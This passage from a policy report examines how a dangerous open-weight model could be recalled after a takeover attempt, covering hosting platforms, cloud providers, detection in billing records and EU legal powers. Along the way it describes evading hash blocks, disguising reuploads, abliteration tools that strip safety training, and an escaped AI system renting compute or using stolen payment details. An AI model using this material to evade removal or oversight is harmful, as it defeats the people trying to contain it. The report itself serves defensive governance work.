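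Both removals concerned one or two notorious models that staff could examine by hand, so they are a fair precedent for removing the base model's own page but a poor one for removing several thousand derivatives. In the Xi case, the company may have had an ordinary licensing reason, but the removal looked political because China had recently blocked the site and similar models stayed online. A government that asks Hugging Face to withdraw a foreign rival's model after an incident will face the same suspicion, and publishing the evidence with the request would help reduce it.

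### Why a hash block misses most copies

The simplest automatic defence against re-uploads is to block known hashes. The platform computes a hash for each file of the recalled model and refuses any upload whose hash matches. False alarms are practically impossible because two different files almost never have the same hash.

Blocking uploads by hash only catches exact copies. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 256 bits, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so a platform can't find near-copies by searching for similar hashes. An uploader can defeat the block without changing how the model behaves by editing the descriptive text at the start of a file, or by splitting a 1.5-terabyte model into pieces of a different size.

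Most altered copies have a more innocent origin, because quantizing (compressing) a model always produces a new file. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) surveyed models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the safety training, and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed versions repackaged from such models, about 2.4 per original. Blocking the hashes of the originals would have stopped none of the compressed versions, which are the ones that run on a laptop.

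A responder can extend the block by adding the hash of every listed derivative. That stops people from reposting the same files, but anyone who has the original weights can quantize them again with a slightly different setting and get a file with a new hash.

Comparing the weights, as some provenance tests do, would be harder to evade. Quantization only rounds the numbers, so a small sample of an upload's weights should still closely match the original once software has put both into the same layout. Hugging Face gains very roughly 3,900 models a day at the growth rate estimated earlier, and checking each of them against one recalled family looks feasible. The check would still miss distilled models, might miss heavily altered ones, and wouldn't catch uploads to platforms that don't run it.

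### Civitai's ban on models of real people

The closest thing to a recall of a whole class of models happened on Civitai in 2025. The site hosts image models and, mostly, adapters that make an image model draw a particular character, style or person. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found that by January 2025 it held 33,804 adapters made to reproduce a real individual, 15% of its total. People were using such adapters to make pornography of women without their consent.

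In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai stopped people earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. In late May it banned models depicting real people, citing the payment processors again and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. According to a mirrored copy of the announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), the removal had to be complete within the week, and uploaders would keep access to their own files until then.

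Wagner and Cetinic counted at least 50,000 models deleted from Civitai in this removal, far more than the 33,804 in their January data. Models uploaded between January and May may explain part of the difference, as may models that Civitai had never marked as showing a real person. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that Civitai had previously removed 5 to 10 models a month.

By July, over 5,000 of the deleted models were back online on Hugging Face, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Volunteers had organised on the chat service Discord and were still sharing and reuploading files when the article appeared. Some passed around a program that copied models in batches from Civitai to Hugging Face.

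The new pages had names such as "LORA" and "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face found nothing, and moderators searching for suspicious names would have missed nearly all of the copies. People found the models through a separate website that the archivists had built. A visitor could enter a model's old name, its old Civitai address or its SHA-256 hash and get a description, sample images and links to the new copies.

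Moderators could have used the hashes just as well. Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet listing the name, former address and hash of every model they had recorded as deleted, and 404 Media's reporter used it to find the copies through the index. A platform with the same spreadsheet could have searched its own storage for matching files, whatever the pages were called. Hash matching works poorly against people who alter files, but these archivists wanted people to find exact copies.

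#### What the advance notice did

Civitai had a decent reason to give notice, since it let people save their own work. The official grace period probably did limited damage on its own, because it covered only uploaders and lasted only days. Users had longer warning from the steps before it. They began organising the archive earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that pressure from payment processors would force changes, and they worked faster after it announced the ban. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, found a sudden, large migration of such models from Civitai to the archive site CivArchive right after the April policy change. The timing strongly suggests that the policy caused the migration, but doesn't prove it.

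If a platform warns uploaders of derivatives before a recall removes their pages, other people have time to copy the files. The platform can avoid this by taking the files offline first and explaining immediately afterwards. If it disables the pages instead of deleting them, uploaders who need their work back can ask for it.

#### What share survived

The 5,000 copies that reappeared within two months are about 10% of 50,000, or about 15% of the 33,804 adapters counted in January. The 5,000 figure is a minimum for the number of models that survived, because it includes only the copies a reporter could trace on one platform through one index, while volunteers were still adding more. It leaves out copies on other sites, in private channels and on people's own drives. Nearly all the models could have survived, since any model that even one person had downloaded may still exist.

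The archivists presumably didn't save models at random either. If they started with the popular ones, the 10% of models that reappeared would account for much more than 10% of earlier use.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan community that makes fake nude images, reports a much higher figure. Members shared almost all their models through a single archive site, and 63% of the models shared that way had been deleted from their original platform at least once but were still available to download. The site exists to preserve deleted files, and people link to it when the original has gone. The sample therefore leaves out every model that vanished for good, so 63% is not the survival rate for deleted models in general. The study does show that one well-known archive can largely undo a deletion for people who know where to look.

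### What happened to the reuploads, and to demand

Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still online more than a week after 404 Media's report, and that a handful of accounts had uploaded much of the collection. Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of the pages it had reviewed, and by 24 July the company had removed some of them. Others stayed up, including one for a model based on an actress who was 15 in the film its description referred to. The prolific uploaders kept their accounts. The company's spokesperson asked people to report anything that broke the rules.

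Hugging Face's rule may have been part of the difficulty, because it was interpreted in two ways. 404 Media read it as banning sexual content made without consent but not models that reproduce a person's face, while *Deepfakes on Demand* describes it as explicitly prohibiting models of identifiable people without their consent. The same adapter can make a satirical picture or a pornographic one, so it could be judged by what it can do or by how it has been used. A recall would raise the same question about each derivative, because an owner could truthfully say that theirs had only ever sorted invoices. Hugging Face would need an agreed list of derivatives and a decision to remove everything on it. Otherwise, its staff would have to argue over thousands of pages one at a time.

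No published study appears to compare downloads of the banned models before and after the ban, which would show whether the deletion reduced use. *Monet* reports an average of 23,023 downloads per harmful model on CivArchive and 1,549 on Civitai. These averages are based on running totals for different sets of models, and a few very popular files could dominate either one, so the gap does not show that the ban backfired. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found over 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for coded terms such as "petite" and "undress", though a search term does not prove what a model is for.

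Behaviour is a little easier to track than downloads. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) followed forum activity through a period that included new British online-safety rules, the closure of the largest deepfake pornography site and Civitai's policy changes. Activity moved from one forum to another, with no evidence of an overall slowdown. In five of the seven cases studied, the forums' deepfake pornography sections grew faster than their other sections. This is discouraging evidence about people who badly want banned material, but much weaker evidence about the typical business running a recalled language model, which can switch to another one.

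The files also differ in size. Image adapters are so small that thousands of them fit on one drive. A 1.5-terabyte upload is hard to disguise as a "Test model", because few repositories are that big and a platform can sort by size. The smaller model in the hypothetical case would be easier to hide, since a quantized copy would look like many other files of a few gigabytes.

### Models with their safety training removed

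Responders would probably most want to take down derivatives whose makers deliberately removed the safety training, but platforms mostly leave these up. The most common removal method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing a request and suppresses it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024.

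Other counts are larger because they include other methods and repackaged copies:

| Source | Period covered | Models on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) | To March 2025 | 11,598 with safeguards removed |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Over 6,000 abliterated |

None of these counts is complete. 10a Labs searched by keyword and had a language model sort the results without human checks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found about as many a year earlier by a different method, so the 10a Labs total is probably too low. The growth is clearer than the total. 10a Labs counted about 89 new originals per month before the release of Heretic, a free tool that automates abliteration, and about 338 per month afterwards.

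Platforms usually respond to unsafe models by labelling them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* found that 1,916 of its 11,598 models, or 16.5%, carried the tag "Not For All Audiences", and it counted these as models that Hugging Face had flagged for breaking its policy. The tag adds a pop-up warning to the model's page, which visitors can dismiss with one click. The 16.5% figure may overstate how much Hugging Face intervenes, because its instructions let any user propose the tag and the page's owner accept it, so some uploaders may have labelled their own models.

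There are reasons to tolerate these models. Security researchers use them, and police can use them to simulate an attack, as people interviewed by NPR pointed out. But tolerating them means a recall would require Hugging Face to do something it doesn't normally do, on a scale it has not attempted.

10a Labs' data suggests first contacting the three accounts that produced 52% of the compressed copies of models stripped of their safety training. Messaging them in the first hour would be more useful than messaging several hundred of the accounts that do the stripping. There are at least 1,055 of those, and 61% have published just one such model. The largest of the three, mradermacher, takes requests from the public and runs a partly automated conversion process. If somebody asks it to convert a renamed copy of the recalled model, it might do so without anyone noticing what the file is.

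Removing such an account still leaves copies of its models in circulation. The second-largest repackager, Triangle104, had published 936 compressed models before its profile and files disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that copies persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many, or whether the platform or the owner took down the originals.

For people who build applications, other platforms matter at least as much as Hugging Face. Ollama is a program for running models on a personal computer, with its own library of models to download. Among 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards, 43% mentioned Ollama in their documentation and 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. A recall limited to Hugging Face would miss the source mentioned more often. 10a Labs did not examine ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models, or private channels, so its survey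 does not show how many copies they hold.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the abliteration tool Heretic, told NPR that he is already working to keep it available in case platforms take down abliterated models. He says people have used it to make more than 3,500 models with over 13 million combined downloads, and he stripped the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to The Insider's report on a *Financial Times* investigation. A responder acting three months after a model's release should assume that stripped versions have existed since the first day and that someone has thought about where else to host them.

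### When a deleted name comes back

A takedown can create a new security risk if the owner deletes the whole account. Software usually loads a model from Hugging Face by a name that combines the account name and the model name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a deleted account's name becomes available again. Someone else can register it, create a model with the same name and upload any files they like. Programs that still use the old name will then download those files.

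Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models from Hugging Face whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, researchers at Unit 42 registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing hidden code. When someone deployed the model, the code gave the researchers access to the machine running it. They then removed the code. Google has scanned daily for abandoned models since Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, and it stops customers from deploying them. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models by names that anyone could claim.

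Model transfers can cause the same problem less noticeably. If an owner moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name, so programs keep working. If the owner then deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, a model the stranger uploads under the old model's name takes precedence over the redirect, and programs load it without an error that would prompt anyone to check.

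A recall would create these conditions on a large scale. The developer would probably keep its account because it has other models there, but people who had uploaded derivatives might delete theirs in alarm. Unit 42 describes names that owners gave up themselves, and it isn't clear whether Hugging Face also releases the names of accounts it closes as a punishment. An attacker could use an abandoned name to reach the organisations that had missed the recall, since their software would still be requesting it. Someone could also use the name to put the recalled model back at its old address, and every program that had stopped working would start working again.

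The platform can prevent this by reserving the name. It can also leave a notice at the old address explaining why the model was removed and what to use instead. A program that requests the files should get an error with the same message, because many affected users will see their program fail long before they visit the page. These steps take very little work, and Hugging Face would have to do them for derivatives as well as the base model.

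Unit 42 recommends three protections for users, and each affects a recall differently. The first is to pin the version, which means setting the software to load one specific saved state of the model instead of the latest. A pinned program will reject an impostor, but it also won't load a corrected version until somebody changes the setting. The second is to search their code for references to outside models, which would also show an organisation whether it uses the recalled one. The third, for important systems, is to copy the model to storage that the organisation controls and load it from there. This is sound security advice, but it means that the most careful users will have private copies that keep working after Hugging Face has removed every page.

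## Getting cloud and inference providers to refuse the model

Taking files off Hugging Face does not stop copies that are already running. Many of those copies, including nearly all copies of a very large model, run on machines owned by cloud companies or inference providers. These companies can refuse to keep running a recalled model, but only if they know which of their machines are running it.

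### Four ways of running a model

The four main ways to run an open-weight model differ in how much the owner of the machines knows about the model. The speeds in the table are estimates, since no provider is known to have stopped a model after a takeover attempt.

| Way of running the model | What the provider knows | Who can stop it | Likely speed | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed catalogue | The exact model and version | The catalogue's operator | Hours | The operator's right to withdraw a model |
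| Inference service | The files, but not always their origin | The inference provider | Hours for a listed model, days for a renamed one | The provider's terms of service, and sometimes its agreement with the developer |
| Rented machines | The customer, the hardware and the traffic, but not the files | The cloud company, by closing the account | Minutes for a known account, perhaps weeks to find the others | The cloud company's terms of service |
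| The user's own hardware | Nothing, as there is no provider | The owner | Whenever the owner agrees | The model's licence |

A managed catalogue is a set of models that a company selects and offers to its customers. NVIDIA, for example, lists Kimi K3 in its catalogue with a model card of its own. The operator doesn't need a provenance test, because it chose the files itself. Google already stops customers of its Vertex AI catalogue from deploying abandoned models, so at least one large operator has a way to block a model. Some catalogues copy a model onto machines in the customer's own account, where a block on new deployments would leave existing ones running. A contract that promises customers notice before a model is removed would need an exception for emergencies.

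An inference service sells access to models by the amount of text processed. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that when K3's weights came out, seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many providers. OpenRouter could drop a recalled model for all its customers in one step, though they could then open accounts with the providers directly. Renamed derivatives and models that customers upload take longer to find, but providers have the files and can run the provenance tests described earlier without asking anyone's permission.

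The developer may also have a contract with the larger inference providers. Under the K3 licence on Hugging Face, any business that sells access to models and has combined revenue with its affiliates of more than $20 million over 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 or a derivative commercially. Moonshot should therefore know who most of the large providers are, and it could write a duty to stop on request into each agreement. The licence clause itself covers only money, not recalls, and it does not apply to smaller providers.

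Customers who rent machines from a cloud company can load whatever files they like. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) rated closing a customer's account as highly feasible, since cloud companies already do it routinely. They judged that refusing a particular model was not possible at the time unless the company looked at the customer's code or data. If investigators trace a takeover attempt to one rented account, the cloud company can close it without knowing anything about the model, but finding other customers who run the same model is much harder.

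Users who run the model on their own hardware don't depend on a company that could refuse it. The licence still applies to them, but someone would have to discover a breach and go to court over it.

### How OctoML dropped Civitai

In December 2023 the inference provider OctoML stopped serving Civitai, the image-model site discussed above, within days of a scandal and without a court order. OctoML had been running the image generator on Civitai's website, using Amazon's servers. 404 Media reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography".

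The same outlet's follow-up, *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, reports that on 5 December, the day of the investigation, Civitai began automatically altering prompts with mature themes so that the images would not show children. It also blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms, although the block missed some celebrities. OctoML then applied its own filter to every image it generated. A Civitai community manager called that filter very conservative and expected it to block harmless images. Soon afterwards OctoML ended its business relationship with Civitai.

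Civitai told its users to complain to OctoML and said it was looking for another provider. By Saturday morning it had announced a potential replacement and said sexual images could return "as soon as tomorrow". 404 Media did not establish whether the new provider started that quickly, but Civitai evidently expected the interruption to last only days.

OctoML could act because the prompts and images passed through its service. The account describes no role for Amazon, which owned the servers. OctoML dropped Civitai as a customer rather than refusing particular models, so Civitai kept every model and could move them all to another provider. In a recall, a responder would need to contact the likely replacement providers as well as the current one, preferably on the same day.

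Most customers would probably resist less than this case suggests. Civitai's chief executive put the share of mature content at under 20% and one user claimed 90%, but sexual images clearly mattered to its business. A company that uses a language model to answer customer emails has much less reason to search for a provider willing to run the recalled one.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Refusal has more effect on large models because few people own the hardware to run them. A model normally runs on accelerators, chips built for the calculations it performs, and its weights have to fit in their memory. K3's 2.8 trillion weights come to 1.4 terabytes by the earlier estimate, but Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports a measured download of 1,560.94 gigabytes. The download is larger partly because the format also stores scaling factors.

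K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of those weights for each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 small sub-networks, called experts, of which 16 are active per token, and 104 billion active weights in total. This cuts the calculation by a factor of about 27, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed, since the next token may need any of the experts.

K3's memory needs set the minimum number of accelerators. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models, says that K3 barely fits on a machine with eight NVIDIA B300 accelerators. It needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory, because eight of them can't quite hold the weights alone. According to Spheron, a cloud company, Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators.

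Hyperstack, which also rents out accelerators, ran K3 on the H100, an older accelerator that the vLLM recipe leaves out. An H100 has about 79 gibibytes of usable memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). Split evenly across 16 H100s, the weights would take up 91 gibibytes on each, which is too much. Split across 32, they take up 45 gibibytes on each, which leaves room for the model's working memory. The software also has to divide K3's 96 attention heads evenly among the accelerators, so 32 is the only number that works with this card.

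The 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, or $2 each, for spare capacity that the cloud company can take back when it needs it. At that rate, a month would cost about $47,000. The hourly price comes from a single run by a company advertising its own service, but a small business or a criminal group could easily afford it.

A bigger problem for a recall is how quickly a refused customer can move to another provider. The download took about 32 minutes on each of four machines, and K3 was answering requests 11 minutes after the software started. Once the customer has an account elsewhere with 32 free H100s, it can have K3 running again in under an hour. If only one cloud company refuses, the customer is delayed by about a morning.

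A takedown on Hugging Face would stop some copies rented on spare capacity within days, even if the cloud companies did nothing. Hyperstack ran K3 on spare capacity with the weights on temporary storage, and it advises customers to treat such a cluster as disposable. After an interruption, a customer who had saved no other copy would have to download K3 again.

### The same sums for a laptop

An 8-billion-weight derivative of the hypothetical small model needs about 4 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, or about 4.5 if the overhead is similar to K3's, plus a gigabyte or two of working memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can run it without a separate accelerator. If the laptop draws 60 watts and electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour of use costs about one cent.

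| | Kimi K3 | 8-billion-weight derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1,561 GB | About 4.5 GB |
| Hardware | 8 B300s, 16 B200s or 32 H100s | One laptop |
| Cost per hour | $64 for 32 rented H100s | About 1 cent of electricity |
| Download at 100 megabits per second | About 35 hours | About 6 minutes |
| Companies that could refuse | Cloud companies and inference providers | None |

Even if every cloud company refused the small model, its users could move it to a computer they already own. Refusal would mainly affect businesses that run it on rented machines to serve many customers. A cloud company would also struggle to spot the model, because it needs only a single accelerator, like thousands of similar jobs.

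The gap between the two models is narrower in practice than the table suggests, because heavier compression makes large models easier to run at home. Novita AI's *Kimi K2.5 VRAM Requirements* describes a version of an earlier Moonshot model compressed from about 600 gigabytes to about 240, at roughly 1.8 bits per weight. At the same rate, K3 would take up about 630 gigabytes, with some loss of quality.

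People can also keep the weights in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than an accelerator's but much slower. K3 reads about 52 gigabytes of weights for each token. A second-hand server with two processors can read at most about 410 gigabytes a second from memory, so it could produce no more than about eight tokens a second, and probably fewer. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second on 16 recent accelerators before adding a further speed-up technique. A patient hobbyist could tolerate the server's speed, but it would be too slow for a system trying to run hundreds of copies of itself.

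Hundreds of copies would be hard to run even on rented H100s. Hyperstack's server could accept up to 49 requests at once, but according to its log, it had working memory for only about 140,000 tokens across all of them. A few agents with long histories would fill that. Each H100 had unused memory, so a better-tuned cluster could hold several times as much, but hundreds of copies would still need many clusters. Cloud companies would almost certainly notice a customer of that size.

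Small models are also becoming more capable. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, note that a model can partly make up for its small size by doing more computation on each question. They cite a technique that let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform on par with o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. This doesn't bring a laptop model up to K3's level, and the extra computation takes time. But a size limit that separates dangerous models from harmless ones this year may not do so next year.

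### Where open-weight models run

The effect of a refusal depends on what share of the model's use passes through companies that can refuse. Nobody appears to have measured this share, and each available dataset covers only part of it.

Token counts come closest to measuring use. OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by the number of tokens it handles, and a responder could use its traffic to decide which inference providers to call first. But Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's figures in their study of open models, finding that its range of models and users was limited and that the figures favoured models without an API (a way for software to send requests) elsewhere. OpenRouter also can't count requests sent directly to a provider, or use of a model on a company's own servers or on a laptop.

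**Downloads** have roughly the opposite bias. They exaggerate local use because every laptop needs its own copy, whereas an inference provider might download a model once and serve thousands of customers. Automated software also inflates the counts. Longpre and colleagues found that vLLM's routine tests kept downloading an old, small model that hardly anyone used. They counted at most one download per user per day and, for their main rankings, only downloads within a year of a model's creation.

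Their figures do suggest that a lot of use is local. Of recent downloads, 16.4% came from lmstudio-community, mostly of models repackaged for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer. Another 2.6% came from mlx-community, which converts models to run on Apple computers. Download figures don't show how often people use the models.

The location of **computing capacity** shows where large models could run. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites two studies that give different impressions of how concentrated this capacity is. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. A 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted cloud regions, the areas in which a cloud company groups its data centres, and found 49 with GPUs in the United States and China together and 52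 in the rest of the world.

American companies could refuse access to most of the world's large-model computing, measured by performance, but about half of the cloud regions that rent out GPUs lie outside both countries. Epoch's performance figure leaves out laptops and small servers, and most of the capacity it counts probably never runs an open-weight model. The count of regions covers only public clouds and gives a small region the same weight as a huge one. The region count may matter more for a recall, because a single copy of K3 needs only 32 H100s.

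### The case for cloud companies as a control point

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should treat cloud companies as intermediaries, much like banks, which check who their customers are, keep records and block suspicious transfers. Cloud companies are in a similar position because a few large ones supply most of the hardware for advanced AI and can physically switch it off. They already record customers' identities, the hardware each one rents, its power consumption and its network traffic, mainly for billing and maintenance.

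Heim and colleagues say that the records could help link an incident to the people responsible. In a recall, investigators could also use them to find other machines that the same customer rented. But the records are only as reliable as the identity checks behind them, and Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of the information they give. An AI system that had stolen someone's payment details could presumably do the same.

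Their proposal focuses on training new models, so most of it does not cover people who run existing ones. One of its main elements was a US executive order, no longer in force, that required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues calculate that such a run would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Running a copy of K3 takes about 1,900 times fewer H100s, so a reporting rule set at that level would not cover anyone running it. The proposal also leaves out companies that sell access to ready-made models, although they are best able to identify a recalled one.

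*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI models while they are running. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. But Ansari finds that the controls hold up against evasion only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium skill, and that none is adequate against a government that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove controls built into the model, but a provider's own controls can survive it.

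These ratings come mostly from one person's reading of documents from four vendors. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreed exactly on five, and differed by one step on the other two. The result is more encouraging for a recall than it first sounds, because most companies running a recalled model would not want to keep a dangerous system going, so the conditions the controls need would probably be met in most cases.

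### Finding the model in billing records

A cloud company may be able to narrow down who is running K3 without opening customer files. Running K3 has two unusual requirements that the company's billing system could detect. The customer must rent one of a few hardware combinations, such as eight B300s or 32 H100s, and each machine must load all 1.56 terabytes of weights before it can start. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies measure data going in and out of a cluster. A search for large clusters that received about 1.56 terabytes per machine after the release date would produce a short list of customers to ask.

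The list would miss people who load K3 from storage inside the same cloud, and it might miss more heavily compressed versions because they are smaller downloads. It would also include customers running other very large models. But the company only needs enough evidence to justify asking a customer about its model. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers to declare what they run and following up where the answers don't match the technical data. In a recall, an honest customer might learn from the company's question that its model was affected.

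Automated classifiers could help, but they would be much less reliable than their reported accuracy suggests. Heim and colleagues describe a classifier that told apart ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using only technical data from the machines. The researchers had run most of the jobs themselves, and real customers' jobs would be messier. There would also be many false alarms, as with provenance tests. If 100 of a cloud company's 2,000 customers with large enough clusters run K3, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction would flag 95 of those 100, along with 95 customers who don't run it.

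A customer who had switched to a corrected version would look almost the same to the classifier as one still running the recalled model, because the two versions would have the same structure and size. The provider could tell them apart only by checking the model files or taking the customer's word.

### Customer privacy

Privacy is the most serious objection to going further. Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code or data except to keep the machines working or when the law requires it. Heim and colleagues call routine direct access unacceptable. Ansari adds that checking the individual requests people send to a model intrudes on privacy much more than checking whether a company is training a model.

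A recall can avoid most of this intrusion because the company needs to know only which model each customer is running and doesn't need to read the conversations. In the longer run, customers might be able to prove that their weights are not those of a listed model by using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can confirm what is inside it without revealing anything else. The H100 has one, but nobody had fully tested such proofs in commercial use when Heim and colleagues wrote. The same technology can also hide a recalled model from the cloud company, so it helps only if customers have to provide the proof.

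### Providers in other countries

If American companies refused to run K3, Chinese companies still could, and K3's developer is Chinese. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recipe links to a version for Ascend accelerators, which the Chinese company Huawei makes, and that version is hosted on the Chinese platform ModelScope. Neither the chips nor the files depend on an American company. By Epoch's figures, joint action by the United States and China would cover about 90% of cluster performance, but the remaining 10% is still far more than the 32 H100s needed to run one copy of K3.

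Heim and colleagues acknowledge that AI work could move to countries with weaker oversight, and they say their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. Gomes argues that restrictions can reduce safety by pushing people to offshore providers and private machines, where nobody can see what they are doing. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips and a survey in which 69% of cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. This evidence is indirect, because neither example involves people moving an open-weight model after a provider refused it.

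Gomes's argument still matters for a recall, because more users would probably stay with a supervised provider if it offered an acceptable replacement. An inference provider that withdraws K3 could send customers' requests to a corrected version or to another open-weight model at a similar price. Many customers would keep using the service, but those with a specialised derivative would have a harder time, since someone might have to repeat the fine-tuning on the replacement.

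### Mistakes that cut off lawful users

A provider that mistakenly closes an account because of one suspicious cluster may also shut down the customer's website, databases and unrelated AI systems. If a hospital or power company depends on that account, the closure could do more harm than leaving the suspected copy running for another day.

Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that a British ban on Chinese open-weight models would most hurt firms that cannot afford the large American developers' fees. It cites an estimate by the venture capital firm a16z that about 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones, though this figure comes from an investor's blog and may not be representative. Recalling one model would hurt these firms much less than banning all Chinese models, provided that other open-weight models stayed available.

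Heim and colleagues list milder steps than closing an account, including limiting its computing power, slowing its access and switching off only the job in question. If a cloud company suspected that a customer was running a copy of the recalled model, it could first block the cluster's outgoing internet connections. That would cut off an escaped system while the customer explained what it was running, and the rest of the customer's account would keep working. The company could then switch off the cluster if the customer confirmed that it was running the recalled model, or restore the connection within minutes if it was running something else.

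## Ordering developers, hosts and deployers to stop

So far, every step of a recall has relied on companies agreeing to help. Most hosting platforms and cloud companies could drop a recalled model under their own rules, but a company that fears losing customers to a less careful rival may wait until a government requires it to act. A legal order removes that choice for everyone it covers. Few laws mention open-weight models, so governments would mostly have to use powers meant for public purchasing, exports or personal data.

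| Power | Whom it binds | What it can require | Speed | Does it reach derivatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The model's provider | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Untested | Only if the derivative has a provider of its own |
| US supply-chain order | Federal agencies and their contractors | Removal and an end to purchases | Immediate on paper, months in practice | Yes, within unclear limits |
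| US export directive | The company that receives it | An end to foreign access | Hours | Probably not, once weights are public |
| China's draft export rules | Exporters in China | Approval before a transfer abroad | Not in force | Apparently not, if the weights are already public |
| US deletion order | The company named in it | Deletion of data and models | Months or years | Yes, if that company holds them |
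| South Korean privacy suspension | The app's operator | A halt to new downloads | Weeks | No |
| Licence termination | People who accepted the licence | An end to use, sometimes deletion | As fast as the developer finds them | Only if the terms passed down |

### The EU's power to request a recall

The EU's AI Act is unusual in explicitly providing for the recall of AI models. It applies to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and calls the company that puts one on the EU market its provider. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission, the EU's executive, "may request" that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

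Despite the word "request", compliance is not voluntary. A provider that deliberately or negligently ignores a request can be fined under Article 101 of the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have publicly requested the withdrawal or recall of any model since.

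The Commission may be able to request a model's withdrawal or recall before it has finished studying the model. Article 93 requires an evaluation to have raised "serious and substantiated concern" about an EU-wide risk before the Commission can request risk-reducing measures, but its clause on withdrawal and recall requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. The Commission's AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Article 94 also gives the provider a right to be heard, normally with at least 10 working days to respond. The Commission can shorten or skip that period in an emergency, and a takeover attempt should qualify.

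It is less clear what the provider would then have to do. Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as any measure aimed at keeping an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure aimed at getting a system back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. These definitions are close to the ones used here, but they concern AI systems, meaning products built around a model, so the Commission would have to apply them to models by analogy.

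Both definitions also depend on a measure's aim, which helps developers of open-weight models. A developer that deleted its own page, wrote to the hosting platforms and large licensees, and published a replacement would not break the law just because a hobbyist kept a copy. But Article 93 does not specify how much effort is enough, so a developer that wanted to do very little could argue that deleting its page was a recall. The Commission could avoid that argument by listing the steps in its request.

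### Fine-tuners, hosts and the open-source exemption

Article 93 binds only providers. Hosting a model that a user uploaded does not make Hugging Face its provider, and neither does using the model to answer emails make a business one. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become the provider of the new version. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original.

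Very few fine-tuners come near that threshold. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 7 × 10²³ operations, and a fine-tuner would become a provider at about 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, a large collection of company documents, takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 1/50,000 of the threshold. Quantizing or merging models involves almost no training, so people who do only these things would never reach the threshold.

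The Commission could send its recall request to the original developer, who has no control over the derivatives, but it would have no provider to write to for nearly all of the thousands of derivatives themselves. The threshold is probably still right for the guidelines' own purpose, since few hobbyists could cope with the paperwork the Act requires of a provider.

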